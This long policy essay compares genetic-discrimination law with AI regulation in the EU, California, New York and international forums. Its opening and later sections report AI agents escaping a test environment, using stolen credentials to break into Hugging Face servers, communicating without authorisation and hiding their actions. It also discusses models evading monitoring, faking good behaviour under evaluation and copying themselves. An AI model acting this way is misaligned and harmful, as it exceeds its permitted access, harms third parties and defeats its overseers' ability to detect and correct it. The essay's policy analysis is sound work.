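AI's critics and defenders often argue about different things because "AI harm" covers both documented events and predictions. The documented events include wrongful arrests, dangerous medical advice and chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm, though a court may still have to decide who was responsible. They also include break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents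 hacked into companies that summer, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done.

The most serious harms from AI are still forecasts. In November 2026, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* described an outside assessment that found that Anthropic, another frontier developer, was using AI to speed up model development significantly. Some researchers fear that companies will soon reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own, and that such rapid development could lead to catastrophe.

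Some evidence falls between the two. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other software can check it for signs of bad intentions. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this monitoring is becoming less reliable in frontier models, and that one of the three had worked on finding the cause of such a drop in OpenAI's Astra models. Losing this ability injures nobody by itself, but it would make it harder to catch a model that later tried to deceive its developers. Genetics had no close equivalent, because an insurer that did not yet use genetic tests was not showing early signs that it would.

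When a harm is documented, a law can often name the act it forbids, as GINA did. For example, it could forbid a company to present a chatbot as a licensed therapist. Unauthorised access to someone's servers is already an offence when a person does it, but a law that requires intent is hard to apply when an AI system gains the access and its developer intended only to run a test. Forbidding "catastrophe through self-improvement" would be useless because the penalty would come too late, so the law would have to forbid some earlier step, such as letting agents change the systems that monitor them. Experts would disagree about which steps are dangerous. The 14-day limit also forbade an earlier step. Parliament chose the appearance of the primitive streak, a visible and somewhat arbitrary point well before the stage that most people would find abhorrent, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

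The other large difference is time. GINA took about twelve and a half years from its first bill to the president's signature. That delay did less damage than its length suggests, because health insurers still had little use for genetic tests when GINA passed. At the same speed, an AI bill introduced in December 2026, when ChatGPT was only four years old, would become law in mid-2039.

But the delay in passing genetic discrimination law came from congressional leaders who would not schedule a vote, and legislatures can move faster. Britain took six years from the Warnock report to the statute. Australia's Parliament banned genetic discrimination in insurance less than three years after the study's final report. Even three years is a long time in AI, so early drafting is worth more than it was in genetics. However, a draft that names particular techniques may be out of date before a vote.

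### Researchers inside the institutions they study

Critics have long complained that ELSI was too close to genomics. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that a programme housed within the genome project could not analyse the project independently, and that it paid too little attention to steering the research itself. The paper still supports the same 5 percent share for geoengineering, provided the funded research is independent. *Unbounding ELSI* (Adsit-Morris, Collins and colleagues, 2023) quotes Eric Juengst, ELSI's first director, who wrote that the programme was to treat genome research as an "unalloyed prima facie good". *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) finds that placing ethics researchers inside genomic medicine projects constrained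 their topics and methods.

GINA did not really test this weakness. The genome institute wanted volunteers for its studies, the advisers wanted to stop discrimination, and the researchers' recommended restrictions on insurers and employers served both aims without requiring the institute to give anything up. When their interests did conflict, as in the dispute of 1996, the advisory group's chair resigned and the group soon ceased to exist, while the grant-holders, who worked at universities, kept their jobs.

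Alignment researchers at frontier developers are more exposed to pressure from their employer, which pays their salaries and controls what they may publish. Their findings may imply that it should delay a product or give up a training method. However, they have access that outsiders lack. Mark Hall could test health insurers from outside with invented customers. An outsider can test a released chatbot in a similar way, but cannot see how a company trained it or what its agents do on internal servers.

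Outside academics are not fully independent either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite a study in which a large majority of the computer science academics examined had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Ties to technology companies make researchers more likely to study questions the companies find useful, though they do not show that any finding is false.

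### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI made the problem public in October 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. By 1 October the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

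OpenAI said the three dismissed safety team members had mishandled sensitive information, violating its policies and breaking the trust its work required. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It denied that the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not publish the specific violations.

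The researchers gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October and in posts on social media:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
- Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported the matter within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
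- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, senior people knew of this and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed the three were dismissed for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that a technique behind Astra raised security concerns.

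The public evidence does not settle who is right. The researchers give a specific account, but they have an interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI's account is vague, though employers often withhold details of dismissals for legal reasons. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in people doing less awkward work. The best test would be the records OpenAI holds of how it treated similar breaches.

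Korbak and others also wrote that colleagues could no longer tell what conduct might get them dismissed, and so had become afraid to speak. This claim does not depend on who was right. It is plausible, since an unexplained dismissal gives others little idea of how to avoid being dismissed themselves, but the letter is not a survey of those colleagues.

One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept METR. On 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as four organisations whose staff would assess its systems from inside the company. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI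 replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. This does not show that the dismissals caused the narrowing, because a company's lawyers might have written the same terms anyway.

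Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right lets readers discount a favourable report if the assessors were not allowed to look at something important. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, had recommended more in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, including continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. No law required OpenAI's pilot. The ELSI programme's budget share was much more secure once Congress had written it into a statute in 1993.

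### How much evidence to require

On AI, legislators face the same question that divided Congress over GINA, whether to act before a harm is common, but with much more at stake. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led over 100 experts in reviewing the science of general-purpose AI for governments. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected against serious harm.

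Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that the review makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse. The review also gives governments little help with timing because, according to the law firm Wiggin, it treats three outcomes as plausible before 2030. Progress could slow, continue or, if AI begins to speed up AI research, accelerate dramatically. By November 2026, the assessment of Anthropic had given considerably more support to the possibility of dramatic acceleration.

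Advocates of "evidence-based AI policy" want a high standard of proof before governments impose costly rules. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani said that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of risk.

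Casado's question about marginal risk is a good one. It resembles the objection to genetic exceptionalism that an insurer may learn little more from a DNA test than from a family history. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no record of past catastrophes exists, but this also counts against confidence that the probability of catastrophe is low.

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that setting too high a standard makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they learn more about a model's crude insults than about its subtle biases. A new kind of harm leaves no record until it happens, and a short run of safe operation is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle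 Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart on its tenth flight. If each flight had a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine successes would still happen about 39 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 9).

They add that industries have used demands for more proof to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels, and that five of Bommasani's co-authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not refute the article's argument. The historical comparison is also selective, because tobacco and fossil fuels are famous for warnings that proved correct. It leaves out any cases in which industry asked for evidence and the feared harm proved rare. Health insurers' use of genetic tests in the 1990s might be one, since Hall and Rich found hardly any such use.

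GINA was still defensible because obeying it cost so little. How much evidence a legislator should require depends on the cost of the rule, as a simple calculation shows. A rule is worth having if

chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of it the rule prevents > cost of the rule

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 units. The costs and effects below are invented.

| Rule | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Chance of harm at which the rule pays |
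|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious incidents | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Companies may not use AI in one specified way | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| Companies may not train models beyond a set limit | 200 | 50% | 40% |

A legislator who puts the chance at 5 percent should support the first two rules and reject the third. Someone who believes the harm would be ten times larger should support all three, since the third would then be worth adopting at a 4 percent chance. The size of the harm is the main disagreement over frontier AI, and data on past harms cannot settle it. The calculation also holds only if a legislature can recover from a wrong decision, which it cannot do if the harm is irreversible.

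Reports filed under the reporting rule would also show whether the costlier rule was necessary, a benefit the table leaves out. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do, and process regulation, which makes them document and disclose what they do. They list 15 aims for process regulation. Bommasani's group also wanted incident reporting, outside testing and a registry, but did not say what regulators should do to bring them about. The two groups therefore agree more about what governments need to know than their rhetoric suggests, and in practice they disagree over whether the law should compel companies to provide that information.

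The genetic record supports legal requirements backed by penalties. GINA's study commission never met, and nobody was penalised for that. OpenAI's assessors depend on an agreement with OpenAI. Much of the evidence that a cautious legislator would ask for stays with the companies that a rule would restrict, unless a law gives someone the right to inspect it.

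## Tracing AI research into AI laws

The drafters of AI laws left better evidence of their sources than GINA's drafters did. In both the European Union and California, the government appointed a panel of experts, received its report and then passed a law on the same subject. Officials in both places named the panel as a source. The tests of influence used on GINA's early bills are still needed, because a government can praise a report for supporting what it already meant to do.

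### Seven European requirements

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed seven requirements but were not legally binding. More than 350 organisations then tested the accompanying checklist. The Commission suggested binding rules in February 2020 and published a bill in April 2021, which became law as the AI Act in 2024.

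Many of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores loan applicants. The table matches these duties to the guidelines.

| 2019 requirement | Closest articles of the AI Act | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system | Close |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management; Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Close |
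| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data; privacy stays with existing data-protection law | Partial |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical file, logs and instructions; Article 50: people must learn that they are dealing with an AI system | Close |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: providers check their data for bias; Article 27: public bodies and some firms assess effects on people's rights | Narrower |
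| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: voluntary codes of conduct | Mostly dropped |
| Accountability | Article 17: quality management; Article 43: a conformity check before sale | Partial, with no right to damages |

The Commission's memorandum on the 2021 bill states that the requirements for high-risk systems were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines", and the Act's preamble lists all seven of the guidelines' principles. Officials wrote the memorandum when they published the bill, so it is better evidence than Slaughter's much later recollection of GINA's origins.

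The experts' checklist included a question about whether a system had a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and Article 14 requires a "stop" button or something similar. But European machinery law had required emergency stops for decades, so a drafter could have taken the idea from there. This makes the match weaker evidence of influence than the disclosure clause that tied Slaughter's bill to the 1995 workshop.

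Product-safety law also supplied the Act's legal form. A company checks its own product against the rules, or in some cases pays an outside body to do so, and then puts a CE mark on it, as it would for a toy or a lift. The expert group did not design this system or set the date for legislation. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, while seeking election as president of the Commission, three months after the guidelines came out. The guidelines may have encouraged her, but the Commission had been preparing an AI policy since 2018.

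Lobbying shaped the guidelines themselves. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had helped draft "red lines" that AI should never cross, but that members close to industry had got the phrase removed. His examples included autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens, which the final guidelines listed only as concerns. After civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament campaigned for bans, the AI Act banned social scoring but exempted military AI. An expert report can therefore be weaker than the law that follows it, and crediting the report with the whole law understates the campaigners' role.

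### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The 2021 bill contained no duties for general-purpose models. National governments began discussing such duties that November, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, was already lobbying for them. ChatGPT probably explains why the Parliament and most governments came to treat the subject as urgent in 2023.

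AI companies opposed strict rules for general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that its models were not high-risk in themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding duties, after lobbying by European developers such as the French company Mistral. In December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November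 2025 to postpone them.

The testing duty resembles a proposal in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023. The paper proposed that developers test whether a model could do dangerous things, such as carry out cyberattacks, and whether it would tend to do them. It came out seven months before the political agreement, so it passes the hoop test. Its co-authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so research and industry are not separate sources here.

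Better evidence comes from the Act's preamble, which mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that make copies of themselves. Few legislators would think of self-copying models unprompted. The phrase about models copying themselves had appeared in a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023, and earlier that year the research group now called METR had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources. The idea therefore probably passed from a safety test to an international code and then to a law. But preambles only help courts interpret a law, and this one does not specify what developers should do about a model that copies itself.

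The influence of research is easier to trace in the EU's 2025 code of practice, because researchers wrote it. The Act called for a code detailing the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, in which about a thousand people took part. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the safety chapter. Signatories must write a safety framework, set the level of risk they consider acceptable, and withhold any model that exceeds it. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

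An early draft also put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every company had to assess, but the final code lets each company decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk. Safety researchers got more of what they wanted than fairness researchers did. Companies also had leverage, because a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

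### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI. According to Lawfare, it would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harms. It would also have required written safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours and protection for whistleblowers. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after several were made, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

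Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence about smaller ones, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

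A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure SB 1047 used. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it concentrates on the largest companies even more than the bill he vetoed. If narrow coverage had decided the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no compulsory audit, shutdown requirement or new liability for catastrophes, which suggests that the strength of SB 1047's duties mattered more to him than its scope. Still, narrow coverage is easier to accept in a law that mostly requires disclosure.

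### The working group's report

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 that August. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the results, first as a draft in March 2025 and then in final form on 17 June. The draft's reviewers included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

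The report takes no position on any bill. It argues that evidence for policy includes predictions as well as observed harm. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do damage without watching one explode. It also concludes that governments should draw on companies' expertise but check their claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify", because tobacco and oil companies hid what their own research had found. It cites an index on which large developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use.

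The table compares the report's main recommendations with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and how they reduce risks | Large developers publish a safety framework and must follow it | Close, for catastrophic risks only |
| Publish security practices for unreleased models | The framework must describe them | Close |
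| Publish test results, with how rigorous and independent the tests were | A report with each new model summarises risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Partial |
| Disclose how training data was obtained | Nothing; a 2024 California law covers part of this | Dropped |
| Disclose how people use models and with what effects | Nothing | Dropped |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | Nothing | Dropped |
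| Clear protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors and risks that break no law | Protects employees whose job is to manage the gravest risks | Narrower |
| Reports of harm from developers, and possibly from users | Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the public may | Narrower |
| Thresholds that the state can update or replace | Fixed in the act; a state department recommends changes each year | Weaker |

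SB 53 adopted most of the report's recommendations on catastrophic risk but almost none on everyday harm. The report recommended that incident reporting cover harms regulators had not anticipated, including financial losses. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, none of which covers losses from a faulty chatbot. Three of the four require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

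An earlier draft let the state's attorney general update the threshold definitions by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final act only has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature, which acts more slowly. Legislators also removed a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrower protection for whistleblowers to late amendments. The act protects an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It would not protect a safety researcher who reported the same danger to an outside evaluator such as METR.

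### How much the report changed

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie study by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors, states that the approach of SB 53 was "first outlined" in the working group's report. The bill's history and text provide good evidence for a link. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing centre. He added provisions on safety frameworks and incident reports in July, three weeks after the working group's final report. The act's opening findings also name the working group and repeat some of its principles.

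The claim still overstates how much of the act came from the report. Safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections were all in SB 1047, which both chambers had passed before the working group existed, so the report fails the hoop test as their original source. The report helped to sort the old bill into parts the governor could accept and parts he could not, and to show him that respected academics, including a critic of SB 1047, supported the acceptable parts. SB 53 would probably have been harder to pass without the report, though Anthropic's endorsement that September and the removal of the audits must also have made it easier to sign.

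As with ELSI, the credit also comes from people who are not independent, though this does not make their praise wrong. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California report and the Carnegie study, and Cuéllar worked on both before moving to Anthropic. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already praised SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Another of the Carnegie writers now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

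California's working group added little wording to the bill but helped win the governor's signature, the only one that had been missing. In the genetic case, ELSI's advisers supplied wording for a bill but had little effect on when it passed. The difference probably comes from who asked for the advice. The ELSI Working Group had no clear route to Congress, whereas the governor of California had requested his report, the Commission had requested Europe's guidelines, and the British government had appointed the Warnock committee on embryo research. Officials who publicly request a report would be embarrassed to ignore it. The drawback is that they also choose the experts.

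### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against the bill for six months. She signed it in December on the condition that the legislature replace much of the text with California's, a change that removed the ban.

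The final law's definition of catastrophic risk is a good example of copied text. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires that a single incident could kill or badly hurt more than fifty people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. SB 53 has the same two figures and list of causes. Two legislatures are unlikely to have chosen the fifty-person threshold independently, even if each decided on its own to regulate catastrophes.

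Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires published safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also register with a new state office by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

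The three states' similar laws are therefore closer to one case of research influencing law than to three. The overlap extends to Europe, where Marta Ziosi, who helped write the Carnegie study, and Anka Reuel, who helped write the California report, were both vice-chairs for the EU's code of practice.

### Where the ideas came from

Alignment and related safety research produced the tests for dangerous capabilities. This research has most clearly influenced a statute in SB 53's fourth kind of incident. A developer must file a report if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers do not have to report deception that happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

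The drafters are unlikely to have invented that exception without knowing the research. In December 2024, Apollo Research and, separately, a team from Anthropic and Redwood Research published experiments in which models deceived their developers under test conditions. Without the exception, the law would have made every such experiment a reportable incident. The working group's report also discusses models that appear aligned in training and behave differently later. The exception is close to conclusive evidence that alignment research influenced the law, though it does not show whether the drafters learned of the experiments from the report, the bill's sponsors or a developer.

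Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the clause would cover the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were in a test, but apparently not one meant to elicit deception, and OpenAI would have to judge whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Published safety frameworks come partly from research and partly from company practice. METR proposed that developers commit in advance to stricter safeguards as their models became more capable. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish frameworks of this kind. SB 53's findings describe these frameworks as an existing industry practice that some developers follow poorly. The law's framework requirement mostly made an existing promise legally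 binding, which is one reason large developers could accept it.

Incident reporting is much older than alignment research, and the working group took its examples from aviation, vaccines, vehicle defects and cybersecurity. AI safety researchers deserve credit for arguing that the method should be applied to AI, but not for the method itself.

Fairness research contributed the duty to check training data for bias, after studies such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. It also produced the "model card", a short public description of a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2019 so that readers could see how well a model worked for different groups of people. California's SB 53 lets developers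 put their required disclosures in a model card, but it does not require the comparison between groups that model cards were designed to provide.

### Whether any law requires an aligned model

None of these laws requires a developer to show that its model pursues what its developers and users intend. The American laws require a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk, follow that description and report certain failures. A developer can therefore limit its obligations by promising little. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, finds that in California "nothing sets a substantive standard" that a frontier model must meet before release.

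The AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them. But it does not define how much risk is too much. Under the code of practice, each company sets that level itself and gives reasons that the Commission's AI Office can question. The Act also requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. This standard applies to the product, but it concerns whether a system does its task reliably, which is only part of alignment.

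Legislators in two states passed a stricter rule, but both governors stopped it. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that rule would have required safety rather than alignment. It would have let developers release a badly aligned model that was too weak to do much harm, and it could have barred a model that faithfully did whatever its user wanted, because such a model might help a terrorist.

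Requiring alignment itself would be difficult because researchers have no accepted test for it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a good result may show only that the model behaves well when watched. Inspectors can check Article 14's stop button, but they cannot yet check a model's aims reliably enough for a court. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the states are right to start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is reasonable if stricter duties follow once the evidence is in, but none of the three state laws triggers them automatically.

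California may be reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill with audits and a shutdown duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, and kill switches. The agents' break-ins that summer are a likelier reason for the change than any new paper, though the ideas were available because researchers and campaigners had already put them into SB 1047.

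### Credit for the binding rules

The grades below separate the wording of each set of rules from its passage and timing.

| Rules | Main rival causes | Research's credit for the wording | Research's credit for passage and date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Product-safety law; von der Leyen's promise | Large | Small | High |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | ChatGPT; national governments; industry lobbying | Moderate | Small | Moderate |
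| EU code of practice | The Act's demand for a code; the need for companies to sign | Large | Small | High |
| SB 53 | SB 1047; companies' own frameworks; industry lobbying | Large for safety research, small for the working group | Moderate, through the working group | Moderate |
| RAISE Act | SB 53; the governor's wish for similar rules | Large, but mostly through SB 53 | Small | Moderate |

The influence of industry lobbying is visible mainly in what the laws leave out: audits and liability in California, the release ban in New York, and stricter duties for general-purpose models in Europe. This influence is easy to exaggerate, because legislators may drop an audit requirement for other reasons, such as a shortage of qualified auditors. Draft amendments and lobbyists' letters would show why each provision was left out.

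Civil-society groups had the most influence at the start, when they sponsored the American bills and demanded bans in Europe. Some of them also do research, so part of their credit belongs to both research and advocacy. The Center for AI Safety, for example, publishes technical papers and helped sponsor SB 1047. Similarly, Jane Tiller studied Australia's insurance moratorium and campaigned to replace it.

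### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups as signatories, with others still able to join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are not on the Canadian list. It lists nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

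The text reflects more alignment research than most of the laws do. It lists "model misalignment, including loss of control" as a risk to manage. Developers commit to having mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

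The shutdown commitment resembles a duty in SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 before signing the Paris Call in 2026. OpenAI's view of the danger may have changed, but a promise is also easier to accept than a legal duty because nobody can sue over it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk, and it promises "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", few of which yet exist for frontier models. The Call is good evidence that safety researchers' concepts have reached presidents and chief executives. Voluntary promises made in Seoul in 2024 later became legal duties in California, and the Call could have a similar effect, but only if a legislature acts on it.

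### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, began with something close to anticipatory ethics research. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, before such weapons were in general use, and the British group Article 36 soon introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". In November 2013 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

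On 21 November 2026, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed only to keep talking for another two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they are to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. It also reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, without success. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The campaigners put the issue on the agenda and supplied much of its vocabulary, but they have not secured a binding rule.

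The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, as House committee chairs once blocked GINA. An American election removed those chairs, but no single election could remove every government that objects to a weapons treaty.

Consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because in 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. That ban drew on earlier work by medical and legal experts convened by the Red Cross. But the major powers could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas they expect autonomous weapons to matter in their next war. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as opponents of anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. They would get binding rules sooner, but the United States and Russia could stay out, as they did with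 the landmine treaty.

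## Writing AI rules that can be enforced

A legislature with the votes to pass a binding AI rule still has to write one that can be enforced. It must decide whom the rule covers, what it forbids or requires, who can detect a breach, who can sue, what an offender pays, and when the rule must be reviewed. GINA is a useful guide to these choices because its drafters got some right and others badly wrong. Its ban on asking for genetic information has won workers more than its ban on using it, and its study commission never met.

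### Whom the rule covers

Some AI laws apply to companies based on how much computing they used to train a model, some based on their revenue, and some based on what they use AI for.

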